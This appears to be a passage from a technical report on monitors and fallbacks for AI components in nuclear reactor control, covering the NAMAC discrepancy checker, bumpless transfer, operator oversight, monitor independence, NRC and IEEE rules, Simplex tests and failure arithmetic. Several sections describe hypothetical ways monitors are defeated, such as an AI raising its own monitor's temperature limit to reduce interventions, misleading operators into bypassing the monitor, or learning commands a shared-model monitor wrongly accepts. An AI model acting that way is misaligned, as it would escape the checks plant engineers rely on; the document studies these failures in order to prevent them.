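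For boron control, checking once a minute can be fast enough. Suppose pure water enters a 250-tonne coolant circuit at 10 kilograms a second, when the boron concentration is 1,000 parts per million. In a minute, the concentration falls by about 2.4 parts per million. If each part per million is worth 8 pcm, this adds about 19 pcm of reactivity, whereas rods withdrawn at 72 steps a minute could add 720 pcm. But water already in the pipes will still reach the core after the flow stops, so the monitor has to include that water in its prediction.

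A minute is also short compared with the hours xenon takes to shift power within the core and the time an AI component would need to retune most controllers safely. But a new setting can still cause a fast disturbance, so a limiter should check it before the controller uses it.

### An early design for a nuclear control system

North Carolina State University's Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system (NAMAC) includes an early monitor that can trip a simulated reactor. The system recommends actions to operators when a coolant pump fails. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) reports tests on a simulator of Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho. One neural network estimates the peak fuel temperature from three sodium temperatures. Another predicts how high the fuel temperature will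 go if operators speed up the second pump by various amounts. NAMAC recommends the option with the largest safety margin.

In the main test, one pump slowed to half speed over 50 seconds. With no response, the fuel exceeded its 685°C limit, reaching 698.8°C about 54 seconds after the fault began. NAMAC recommended running the other pump at 150% of its normal speed, and the fuel then peaked at 655.5°C. The team paused the simulator while NAMAC calculated, so the test did not count calculation time against the time available to respond.

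NAMAC's monitor, the discrepancy checker, compares the plant's response with the predicted response after an operator acts on a recommendation. A large difference suggests that the prediction, and possibly the recommendation, was wrong, so the checker calls for a trip. The 2020 evaluation did not include the checker. In pump failures more severe than those in the training data, NAMAC sometimes predicted that the fuel would stay below its limit when it did not, which is the kind of error the checker is meant to catch.

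*Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2021) describes the next version, which had a definite rule. The checker runs 100 and 200 seconds into a 250-second simulation. It calculates the typical difference between predicted and measured core power, as a percentage of the initial power. It does the same for the fuel temperature, using the diagnosis network's estimate in place of a measurement. If either result exceeds 10%, the checker trips the simulated reactor. In a demonstration with a familiar pump failure, all the results were below 1%.

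The team also simulated 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. One of the two measures exceeded 10% in three of them. All three involved a complete loss of torque at 10% a second. The rule therefore picked out failures that NAMAC predicted especially badly.

The timing of the trip is less convincing. In the demonstration, the fault began 10 seconds into the run. If it also began then in the severe cases, the pump had lost all its torque 80 seconds before the first check. In the 2020 test, a milder failure took the fuel over its limit in less than a minute. The 2021 results include the size of the prediction errors but do not show that a trip at 100 seconds would have protected the fuel.

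The 10% limit is also loose, and Lin and colleagues chose it only for demonstration. The fuel normally runs at about 600°C, so the checker would accept a typical error of nearly 60°C, although the safety limit is only 85°C above normal. The checker takes its fuel temperature from the same network that NAMAC uses to choose its recommendation, so one error could affect both the recommendation and the check.

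Later work tried other kinds of checker. One used logic programming, in which engineers write explicit rules and the computer derives conclusions from them, and also took into account how closely the situation resembled the training data. Wang, Lin and Dinh developed a method for recognising unfamiliar data in NAMAC's networks, which worked when they chose a suitable uncertainty measure and threshold.

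Athe, Lin and Dinh (2024), in *Using Generative AI to Implement the Discrepancy Checker*, tested two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without connecting them to the simulator. The models had to judge whether readings were within the ranges listed in a short file. A version of GPT-3.5 that the team had trained further on the file mostly repeated one alarm message regardless of the reading. When GPT-3.5 could look up the file instead, it answered that 600°C did not exceed a maximum of 580°C. GPT-4 handled the same cases correctly and made only rare errors elsewhere.

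Today's language models are far more capable, but they are still an odd choice for comparing a reading with two limits. A line of conventional code can do this, and engineers can verify that line. A language model might be more useful for Athe and colleagues' other purpose, answering operators' questions about manuals and procedures.

### Switching without a jolt

Transferring control from the AI to a conventional controller can itself disturb the plant. Many conventional controllers include an integral term, which adds up past errors so that a small, persistent one eventually produces a correction. If the controller keeps adding while the AI is in control, the total can become very large. Suppose the AI holds the coolant 1°C above its target for 30 minutes, and the integral term adds half a step a minute to the rod speed for each degree-minute of error. When the controller takes over, this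 term alone contributes 15 steps a minute, although the coolant is only 1°C off target.

Engineers use bumpless transfer to prevent a sudden jump in the command when control switches from the AI to the conventional controller. While the AI is in control, the conventional controller continually resets its integral term so that its output matches the command in use. After the switch, its output starts from that value and changes gradually. The controller should match the last command that the monitor accepted, because if it matched the rejected command, it would start by repeating the error.

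If an AI component tunes settings instead of moving equipment, removing it leaves its last settings in place. Adelard recommends that operators be able to edit those settings or return the system to a trusted state, such as one with a preset lag in the steam generator level controller.

Control can also switch back and forth between the network and the fallback. Suppose the fallback takes over when the coolant is more than 3°C off target and returns control as soon as the deviation falls below 3°C. If the network still pushes the temperature up, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds and wear out the rod drives. Sensor noise can have the same effect even when the network works properly. Rapid switching can make a plant unstable even if each controller would keep it stable alone, because each switch may come before the disturbance from the last one has died away.

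Two simple rules reduce this problem. Hysteresis makes the limit for returning control to the AI stricter than the limit for removing it. For example, the fallback might take over at 3°C and return control only below 1.5°C. A minimum dwell time keeps the fallback in control for at least a fixed period, such as ten minutes. A long enough dwell time lets the disturbance settle, but it also keeps the AI out of use after a false alarm.

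A return to normal temperature is weak evidence that the AI is fit to resume control, because the fallback brought the temperature back. Engineers should also confirm that the cause is gone, for instance by checking that a failed sensor has been replaced. Meanwhile, the AI can run in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and produces commands that the monitor checks but the plant does not carry out. If the monitor still rejects those commands, the fallback stays in control.

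Shadow running also matters for networks that store recent readings, such as NAMAC's later prediction network. When Lin and colleagues tested that network on 5,000 simulated transients, its typical error in fuel temperature was about 47°C with no history and about 3°C with five seconds of history. A network that took control immediately after a restart could therefore make its worst decisions in the first few seconds.

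A cautious design would require an operator to approve returning control to the AI, and would lock the AI out after repeated interventions. Otherwise, an AI with a persistent fault could regain control several times a day, and the fallback could fail at each handover.

### The operator as fallback

Adelard describes three levels of human oversight. A person can order each task, approve the AI's main decisions, or supervise and intervene when necessary. Adelard considers approval the most realistic level for nuclear uses but warns that it may not suit rapid decisions. If power will reach its limit in 13 seconds, even a supervisor might intervene too late.

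Nuclear designers commonly assume that operators will take no protective action in the first 30 minutes of a serious fault, and they automate any action the plant needs sooner. Response times can also vary widely. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of an automated car when there was no emergency. A reactor operator may have to read many more displays than a driver before choosing an action.

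An operator can limit the harm before finding its cause. Adelard distinguishes four stages: noticing that something may be wrong, establishing that there is an error, controlling its effects, and correcting it. A single switch that stopped the rods and disconnected the AI would let an operator act at the first stage. But an operator is a poor fallback for errors that look plausible, unless an automatic monitor raises the alarm.

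People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. An operator who supervises a reliable AI component may wait months for its first serious error.

Reliability can also lead people to trust a system too much. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated flying task in which an automatic system detected engine faults but sometimes missed one. Volunteers noticed about a third of the misses when the system's reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied. The volunteers were not professional operators, and the effect disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Control-room staff usually have other work, so the finding is still concerning.

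Skills can also fade, some faster than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual control remained mostly sound, but many had trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The corresponding danger for reactor operators is that they could still move the rods by hand but would be slower to work out how the plant's state was changing.

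Evidence from nuclear control rooms is less discouraging than evidence from laboratories, where more automation helps with routine work but leaves people worse at coping when it fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning reported in 2020 that this trade-off did not appear when they studied licensed operators in a realistic plant simulator. Trained crews with procedures may therefore do better than laboratory volunteers. But the automation in that research was conventional, and operators could learn how it worked. A neural network can fail in ways its operators have never seen, and Adelard says that current AI cannot give a meaningful explanation of its outputs.

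Adelard also suggests reversing the roles, so that the operator makes the decision and an AI component raises an alert if its own output differs. The operator then keeps practising the task and does not have to take over in a hurry. This suits complex or monotonous decisions that the operator has minutes to make, but it loses the speed that might have been the reason for using AI.

Where the AI keeps control, Adelard expects operators to be able to do its task by hand or with conventional tools. This requirement is reasonable for steady rod control, but impossible to meet if only the AI can perform the function. Designers then need a plant condition that does not require that function, such as a lower power level, and a way to reach it without the AI.

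## Keeping the monitor independent of the AI

A monitor protects the plant only if whatever makes the AI component fail does not also disable or mislead the monitor. Running the monitor on its own computer is not enough, because if it reads the same faulty sensor as the AI, it can approve a bad command even while working as designed.

### The parts of independence

Independence has at least seven parts, and a design can have some of them without the others. The most obvious is separate power and hardware. Suppose the network that sets rod speed and its monitor run on the same computer. If the computer freezes, both stop, but the rod drives may keep carrying out the network's last command. A second computer helps only if it has its own power supply and cooling. Engineers often add a watchdog, a simple timer that stops the rods unless the monitor resets it every second or so.

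A monitor can also fail because its messages do not get through. In August 2006, heavy traffic on a data network at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama made the controllers of two recirculation pumps unresponsive. Both pumps stopped, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. If a faulty AI component flooded a network it shared with the monitor, the monitor's command to stop the rods might arrive too late.

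Shared sensors are harder to avoid, because a plant has a limited number of instruments. If the failed turbine pressure channel feeds both a rod controller and its monitor, both calculate the same false target temperature, so the bad command looks correct.

The monitor may also share a plant model with the AI. If engineers train a network on a simulator that underestimates the effect of xenon, and the monitor uses that simulator for its predictions, the network and the monitor can both treat the same unsafe plan as safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that predict the results of actions, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose results a model predicts too optimistically. A network trained on the monitor's model could therefore learn to prefer commands that the monitor wrongly accepts.

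When the monitor is also a learned component, its independence depends partly on its training data. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) covers image-recognition systems that could read gauges or watch for fires in nuclear plants. Developers often train such systems on public datasets and cannot always tell how much those datasets overlap. Two models from different suppliers may therefore have learned from the same pictures, which makes their diversity doubtful. The overlap can also inflate test results.

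Separate development teams and tools reduce the chance that one misunderstanding affects both the AI and the monitor. If the same team builds both and believes that a sensor reports gauge pressure when it reports absolute pressure, both will misread the pressure by about one atmosphere. But separate teams can still make similar mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would explain.

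The AI must have no authority over the monitor. Suppose an AI component tunes controller settings to reduce interruptions, and the monitor's temperature limit sits in the same settings file. Raising that limit by 3°C would also reduce interruptions, because the monitor would intervene less often. If the AI has permission to write to the file and its score improves with fewer interventions, it could raise the limit without any intention to escape supervision. Designers can keep the limits in memory that only a person with a physical key can change, and give the AI no command that switches the monitor off.

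The AI can also influence the monitor through people. Adelard's report for ONR notes that an AI component with no connection to a safety function can still affect that function through the information it gives staff. For example, a mistaken diagnosis from the AI might convince an operator that the monitor is faulty and needs to be bypassed. The operator should have to confirm such a diagnosis from another source before bypassing the monitor.

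### What the nuclear rules already require

Nuclear regulators have long applied most of these ideas to the separation of protection from control. In the US, the main requirements are in the NRC's General Design Criteria for power reactors:

- Criterion 22 covers the protection system's own redundant channels. Natural events, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents must not make the channels lose their protective function, and designers must use diversity as far as practical.
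- Criterion 24 covers separation from control. In the NRC's summary, the plant must still have a protection system that meets all its requirements after any single control component fails. The same applies if a component that both systems share fails or is out of service.
- Criterion 25 covers faults in the reactivity controls, such as the control rods. The protection system must keep the fuel within its design limits after any single malfunction of those controls.

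Criterion 24 allows the protection and control systems to share some components. Suppose four temperature channels feed the protection system, which trips the reactor when any two of them reach the limit. One channel also feeds the rod controller. If that channel fails and makes the controller withdraw the rods, three good channels remain, so the protection system can still trip the reactor even if another one fails.

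IEEE 603, an Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers standard for nuclear safety systems, is binding under NRC regulations. If a single event could make a control system create a dangerous condition and also disable the main protection against that condition, the standard requires other protection that the event cannot affect. A companion standard, IEEE 384, covers physical separation and electrical isolation, including the distances and barriers between cables.

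Data links need similar treatment. A draft of the NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) states that communication faults must not spread and affect safety functions. The processing between a safety sensor and the equipment it actuates must not depend on external systems. To prevent unauthorised electronic access, the NRC would accept a hardware device that lets data flow in only one direction.

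These rules are changing. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) proposed to adopt the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which requires designers to address common-cause failures. The draft guidance accepts measures other than diversity if designers can justify them. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing, with more flexible requirements based on risk.

The General Design Criteria also do not yet set specific requirements for "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" of redundant equipment, though designers must still consider them. Copies of one neural network on several redundant computers would be an extreme case, because every copy would make the same error on the same input. The quoted wording is from the introduction to the criteria, as it appears on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US regulations and checked its copy in August 2026.

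Rules outside the US are similar. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers separation in IEC 60709 and sorts functions by their importance to safety in IEC 61226. The NRC considers both standards generally consistent with the US rules but does not endorse either. In the UK, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* guide its inspectors. Under these principles, no fault or hazard should disable a safety system, and designers should address common-cause failure explicitly.

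The separation rules shield the protection system from all other systems. They do not automatically apply to a monitor on the control side, between an AI component and the rods, but designers can still ask the same questions about it, including whether it would work if the AI stopped, sent nonsense or received a false reading.

The NRC is more lenient with small research reactors. It assumes in its guidance that most non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk without separating the protection system from other equipment, so a design acceptable at Purdue's PUR-1 might not be acceptable at a power plant.

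### Could an AI do something the safety analysis never assumed?

Criterion 25 applies whatever the cause of the malfunction. To meet it, safety analysts assume that the rods start to withdraw and keep going, then calculate whether a trip would protect the fuel. They repeat the calculation for different starting powers and withdrawal speeds. The result is the same whether a broken relay, an operator or a neural network caused the withdrawal.

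For an AI component that controls only rod speed, this analysis already covers most of what could go wrong. However the network behaves, it can only move the rods in or out, and the drives limit their speed. Analysts would still have to check for unusual patterns, such as repeated small movements that slowly disturb the xenon in the core.

An AI component that controls several systems could combine actions in ways the analysis did not cover. Suppose it mistakenly adds pure water to the coolant at the same rate as in the earlier boron example, but for two hours instead of a minute. The boron concentration falls from 1,000 to about 750 parts per million, which adds about 2,000 pcm of reactivity. If the AI also inserts the control rods to offset the reactivity as it is added, the power and temperature stay normal, so neither causes a trip.

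Rods already in the core cannot add their negative reactivity again when the reactor trips. A trip that would originally have left the reactor 2,000 pcm below critical would now leave it just critical.

Analysts already consider accidental dilution with the rods in automatic control. They rely on an alarm that sounds when the rods are too deep, while the operator still has time to stop the dilution. An AI agent that also managed the alarms could remove this safeguard. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, names alarm filtering as a possible use of AI in control rooms, because operators can face many alarms at once during a disturbance. In a real plant, rods this deep would also distort the core's power distribution, which other alarms and trips might detect.

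If each of five actuators can be too high, too low or stuck, there are 15 ways for one of them to fail. Allowing several to fail together raises the total to 1,023 combinations, without counting differences in order and timing. With five separate controllers, most of these combinations would require several unrelated faults, but a single AI component that commands all five actuators could produce any of them through one error.

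On a plain reading, one AI error that moves the rods and changes the boron concentration is still a single malfunction, so Criterion 25 would apply. But listing all such errors is difficult. Adelard explains that hazard analysis usually relies on knowing how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail, and that engineers typically cannot derive either from a trained model. Often failure is not even clearly defined, because the requirements do not specify the right output for every input.

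Designers can avoid much of this problem by dividing the AI's authority. If separate conventional limiters guard the rods, the boron and the feedwater, each using its own measurements, one AI error is less likely to produce a dangerous combination of actions. Designers should also keep the AI away from the alarms that the existing safety analysis relies on.

### The protection system as the last monitor

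The protection system is the most independent monitor an AI component is likely to have. It has its own channels and power supplies, and it works without predicting what the AI will do. A trip removes power from the rod drives whatever the AI commands. Engineers have tested and analysed the protection system to the highest standards in the plant.

Bye, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, distinguishes the control loop from the safety loop, which shuts the plant down in an emergency. He does not think the safety loop is ready for AI. For the control loop, he suggests limiting a learned controller's inputs and outputs, testing it within those limits and relying on the backup safety systems if it fails. The safety claim can then depend on conventional equipment instead of the AI.

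This is the right basis for an early use of AI, but it has weaknesses. The protection system responds only to what it measures. In the dilution example, power and temperature stayed normal while the effect of a trip shrank. The analysis behind the system's limits also assumes certain starting conditions, such as enough rods outside the core. An AI component that slowly moves the plant away from those conditions can weaken the protection without triggering it.

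The protection system also does nothing about damage outside its purpose, such as wear on the rod drives from constant small movements. When it acts, it shuts down the whole plant. A monitor closer to the AI can stop one bad command, keep the plant within the conditions the safety analysis assumes, and show engineers that the AI caused the problem.

The nearer monitor should add to the protection system and never replace part of it. If a plant owner relaxed a trip limit because the monitor had a good record, the plant would depend on the monitor in a way its designers may not have intended.

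### Why the monitor can need a higher safety class than the AI

If the protection system can handle every error by a network that sets rod speed, and the monitor only prevents unnecessary trips, both the network and the monitor can have a low safety class.

Suppose the safety case relies on the monitor to prevent a hazard that the protection system might miss, such as the loss of shutdown capability through dilution. The monitor stops the bad command if the network fails, but if the monitor has already failed, nothing else prevents the hazard. The monitor therefore needs a higher safety class than the network, even though the network is far more complex and does most of the controlling. In British terms, the network might have a category C function and the monitor a category B one.

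US rules make a similar distinction. Al Rashdan and colleagues explain that equipment that is not safety-related mainly has to avoid interfering with equipment that is, although regulators may expect extra quality measures if it affects the plant's overall risk. A plant owner could therefore keep the network outside the safety-related class if the monitor meets the full requirements and the network cannot affect it.

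The claim covers everything the monitor needs to work, so its sensors, the switch that disconnects the AI and the fallback that takes over all need a suitable safety class. A highly reliable monitor adds little if it hands control to a controller that nobody has assessed for the task.

Classification is also a strong reason to keep the monitor physically outside the AI component. Under IEEE 603, equipment that performs both safety and non-safety functions belongs to the safety system, as does any device that isolates safety equipment from non-safety equipment. If designers built a safety monitor into the AI component, they would have to justify the whole component to the monitor's standard, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons for having a monitor.

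### Three places to put the monitor

The simplest place for a monitor is inside the AI component, as extra software that checks each output. There it can read the network's internal values and act without delay. But a crash stops both the AI and the monitor, and a memory error in the AI software could overwrite the monitor's limits. This placement suits health monitors, which need the internal values, as long as the safety case does not rely on those monitors.

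A second option is to run the monitor and the AI on the same computer but separate them with a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system and share of the hardware. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement on two machines in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. A neural network ran in one virtual machine, under Linux. The other ran the monitor and a conventional controller, and only that virtual machine could drive the motors.

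The first test used a pendulum that stands upright on a rotating arm and falls unless a motor keeps correcting it. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region within which the conventional controller is guaranteed to rebalance it. The conventional controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell below 0.1. The monitor ran every 2 milliseconds and checked that the network's commands arrived on time.

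When the team pushed the pendulum hard, the network let it move towards instability. The monitor switched to the conventional controller, which rebalanced it, and the network then resumed control. Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. The network's response, including communication between the virtual machines, took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds across 10,000 samples. The slowest response was barely within the 4-millisecond limit, but the monitor would have treated a late command as a fault.

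The monitor checked the pendulum's present state, so a single bad command could in principle have moved the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues never saw this happen, but they recommend that designers check the predicted next state instead.

The second test used a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. The monitor measured distances with lidar, a laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally sent a stop command. When the team threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent the command within 100 milliseconds.

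The team also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 to 2 metres per second. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop. Communication between the virtual machines added almost no delay, and more than 99% of round trips took 10 microseconds or less.

These tests are good evidence that a monitor behind a hypervisor can be fast enough for demanding control tasks, but much weaker evidence of isolation. The team simulated an attack with an input built for the purpose, and nobody tried to break out of the network's virtual machine. The team also did not test a failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor, any of which could disable the network and the monitor together. On the rover, the network and the monitor used the same lidar distances. Three of the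 researchers have links to the company that develops the hypervisor.

The main advantage of a hypervisor is that it saves space, weight and power. This matters in a drone or a small robot, but a nuclear plant has room for another cabinet. Nesti and colleagues also found the hypervisor complicated to set up, because they had to divide the processors, ports and sensors between the virtual machines.

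The third option is separate equipment with one-way communication. The monitor has its own computer, power supply and sensors, and a hardware device lets it send data to the AI but blocks data in the other direction. This is easy if the monitor watches only the plant, as a safety bag can. But a monitor that checks the AI's commands needs a link from the AI to receive them.

Designers can tightly restrict what that link carries. For example, the AI could send its rod speed demand as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes, and the monitor could pass the demand to the rod drives or block it. A faulty or hacked AI component could send the wrong current, but it could not send software or change the monitor's limits. If the AI has to send a long plan, the link must be digital, and the monitor should accept only messages of a fixed length and format.

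| | Inside the AI component | Same computer, behind a hypervisor | Separate equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power and hardware** | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| **Communication** | Shared memory | The hypervisor controls access | Hardware restricts the direction or content |
| **Authority** | An AI software fault could change the monitor's limits | The hypervisor blocks changes if it works properly | The AI has no route to the limits |
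| **Best suited to** | Health checks that carry no safety claim | Small machines and lower safety classes | Monitors that carry a safety claim |

None of these placements guarantees that the monitor and the AI have separate sensors, plant models, training data or development teams. A monitor in its own cabinet can still use the simulator on which the neural network was trained. Designers have to ensure this separation in addition to choosing a placement.

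### When a monitor may use the AI's outputs

A monitor can read an AI command to check it, but the usual rule is that it must not rely on other AI outputs. If it used the AI's estimate of the coolant temperature, one bad estimate could both cause a harmful command and make it look safe.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the rule is stricter than necessary. It starts from an earlier design for self-driving cars, in which a conventional lidar monitor brakes if the AI misses an obstacle. The monitor cannot tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it may stop the car for something harmless beside the road. The AI already detects the lanes, and the new design lets the monitor use that information.

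To decide when this is allowed, the team maps which functions depend on which others. The monitor protects against errors in the AI's obstacle detection, and there are three cases:

- An independent function neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it. The monitor may use its output.
- An upstream function feeds the obstacle detector. The monitor may not use it, because one error could mislead both.
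- A downstream function depends on the obstacle detector. The team excludes it for now, because using it would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

The mathematics shows what the monitor gains and loses. Let a be the chance that a lane error makes the car's plan unsafe, b the chance that an uncorrected obstacle error does so, and c the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If only the obstacle detector fails, the monitor prevents an unsafe plan with or without lane information. If the lane and obstacle detectors both fail, the chance of an unsafe plan is:

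- a + b − ab with no monitor
- a with a monitor that ignores the lanes
- a + bc − abc with a monitor that uses the lanes

If a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, these chances are 90%, 50% and 70%. A monitor that relies on lane information is still useful, but with these numbers it loses half of its benefit. If the monitor relies on an upstream function, the chance of an unsafe plan when that function and the obstacle detector both fail rises from zero to bc, or 40% with the same numbers, so the team rules out this dependence.

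In simulation, the team made the AI ignore an obstacle and ran each design ten times. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time under the AI alone, but both monitors always stopped it. With the obstacle in the next lane, the car never crashed, but it finished only one run in ten with the original monitor, compared with seven with the monitor that used lane information.

The improvement is large for such a small test, but the conditions were favourable. The obstacles did not move and the sensors always worked. The team also assumed that the lane information was correct, so the test did not cover the one new risk that the design introduces. Bansal and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing lane detection to brakes, which a monitor also has to rely on. But engineers have established methods for testing and certifying brakes, and they cannot yet do the same for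 a neural network.

The definition of independence is also too weak for a nuclear plant. Under it, two functions are independent as long as neither feeds the other, even if they share a sensor or part of a network. In the simulation, a single AI model produced both the lane and obstacle information from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in the model or the sensors could corrupt both outputs at once, and in that case the new design does worse than the old one.

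For example, suppose a monitor checks a network that sets rod speed, and a separate AI component estimates feedwater temperature. A good estimate would let the monitor use a smaller safety margin. The Synergistic Simplex rules would let the monitor use the estimate only if the rod network did not. Nuclear designers should also require separate sensors and training data for the two AI components.

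A safer way to share information is to let the AI's output make the monitor stricter but never more lenient. If an AI component warns of an unusual condition, the monitor could halve the permitted rod speed. A false warning would then cause an unnecessary restriction, and a missed warning would leave the normal limits in place. However, the monitor could not use the AI's output to avoid unnecessary interventions, which was the purpose of the car design.

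Information can flow from the monitor to the AI with less risk. In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor can report to the AI which limit a command broke and let it try again. The monitor checks the new command and uses the fallback if it is also unsafe. In a separate simulation, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs by steering around the obstacle. The team has not yet tested both directions of communication in one system. In a reactor, the second attempt would also have to finish early enough for the fallback to work.

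### AI monitors watching AI

Similar arguments apply when the monitor is itself an AI component. The case for an AI monitor is strongest where no conventional rule can judge the output. For example, a language model that summarises plant alarms might leave out the most important one. A range check cannot detect this, but a second model that compares the summary with the original alarms might.

The main objection to using one model to monitor another is that both may have the same blind spots. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky et al., 2026) notes that when one language model reviews another, the two often share a training lineage. It argues that language models should not automate important safety decisions at all. In the system it describes, learned models propose actions, a conventional rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics model makes the final decision. A proposal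 that breaks a hard limit fails, however good it is otherwise.

The researchers work for the company that built the system, and applying it to reactor control is still partly a research goal. But their objection does not depend on how well the system works. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that the value of using an AI model to evaluate another system depends on whether the model is independent enough and whether its simulations cover the conditions that matter.

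An AI monitor can satisfy some nuclear requirements. Under the NRC's draft guidance, a safety system is predictable and repeatable if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, at times that engineers can define in advance. Bye notes that engineers can, to some extent, confirm that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input. Timing is harder because response times can vary widely with common AI software and graphics processors. A repeatable monitor can also be wrong, in which case it will give the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input.

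Designers who need an AI monitor can make it more independent of the AI it checks by using different sensors, training data and developers. They can also give it a narrower task, such as detecting one type of omission in an alarm summary. They should then test whether it catches the errors the first AI makes, because a monitor with good average accuracy could still share a weakness with that AI.

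An AI monitor's authority should also be limited. It could reasonably prompt an operator to look again, hold the rods still or tighten a limit, but it should not be able to approve a command that a conventional monitor has rejected. With these restrictions, an AI monitor can add useful warnings even if nobody can show how reliable it is, while the safety claim still rests on the conventional equipment.

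## Measuring what a monitor adds to safety

A monitor with its own sensors, power supply and designers should miss fewer of the AI component's errors, but a safety case has to state how many. The basic calculation is:

hazard frequency = rate of unsafe AI outputs × probability that the monitor misses one

In the earlier example, a network issued 12 unsafe rod commands a year. A monitor that misses 1 in 100 of them lets one through about every eight years, and one that misses 1 in 10 lets through more than one a year. A hazard in this calculation means an unsafe command that reaches the rods, not an accident, because the protection system can still trip the reactor after a miss.

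### The chance of a miss when the AI has failed

The second term in the formula is a conditional probability that covers only the times when the AI's output is unsafe. A monitor can do badly at those times even if its overall accuracy is high. For example, if 100 of a million commands are unsafe, a monitor that accepts every command is right 99.99% of the time but misses every unsafe one.

Tests with artificial errors can also mislead. Engineers might give a monitor 1,000 random bad commands and find that it blocks 999. If the network issues 12 unsafe commands a year, they would predict that one gets through about every 83 years. But if half of those 12 commands come from a drifting pressure sensor that the monitor also reads, and the monitor misses them all, six unsafe commands reach the rods each year, 500 times as many as predicted.

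A better test is to run the monitor on errors the network itself has made. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these errors, engineers need about 300 of them, and the monitor must catch them all. At 12 errors a year, collecting 300 from the plant would take 25 years, so most would have to come from a simulator.

The result can also go out of date when the network improves. Retraining might remove nine errors a year that the monitor always caught and leave three that it often misses. The network would then fail less often, but the monitor would miss a larger share of the failures, and the hazard frequency would not change.

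### When nobody can give a figure for the AI

Regulators know of no method for quantifying an AI component's failure rate, so the value of the first term in the formula may be unknown. The cautious response is to assume that the AI could issue an unsafe command at any moment, and so to treat the monitor as being under constant demand.

Assuming that every command is unsafe makes the monitor's task much harder. A monitor that checks one command a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. If it missed 1 in 10,000 unsafe commands, about 53 would get through each year. To reduce that to one every 10,000 years, it could miss only about 1 in 5 billion.

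Constant demand also changes the effect of hardware faults. Suppose a fault silently disables the monitor once in 100 years on average, and engineers test the monitor every month. The fault stays hidden for half a month on average, so the monitor is disabled 1/2,400 of the time. If the AI issues one unsafe command a year, one will occur while the monitor is disabled about once in 2,400 years. Under constant demand, each disabling fault leads to a hazard almost immediately, so a hazard occurs about once in 100 years, and testing more often would not reduce that rate.

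The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because engineers would soon notice a network that issued an unsafe command every minute. A year of shadow running without an unsafe command would give 95% confidence that the rate is below three a year, as long as such commands occur at random and conditions stay the same. Constant conditions are difficult to guarantee after a refuelling or a sensor fault.

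Conventional controllers face a similar limit. For control systems not built as safety equipment, IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, allows no claimed failure rate lower than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An operator would find it hard to justify a lower rate for a neural network.

### Why difficult situations defeat both layers

Engineers can multiply the average failure probabilities of a network and its monitor only if the two fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the product usually underestimates the probability that both fail, even when separate teams build the two layers without contact.

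Their model imagines a large population of programmers who all write a program to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that fail on it, so θ measures how difficult the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

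The first term on the right is what engineers get by multiplying the averages. The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In this model, multiplying the averages therefore never overestimates the risk and almost always underestimates it.

The error can be large. Suppose 1% of situations defeat each layer with probability 0.1, and the other 99% defeat each layer with probability 0.0001:

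| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure probability of one layer | 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Joint failure, if the layers were independent | 0.0011² | 1.2 in a million |
| True joint failure | 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² | 1 in 10,000 |

Each layer fails about once in 900 situations on average. But when the first layer has failed, the situation is probably a difficult one, and the second layer then fails 9% of the time. The hazard formula should use this conditional probability. The true rate at which both layers fail is about 83 times higher than the product of their average failure rates.

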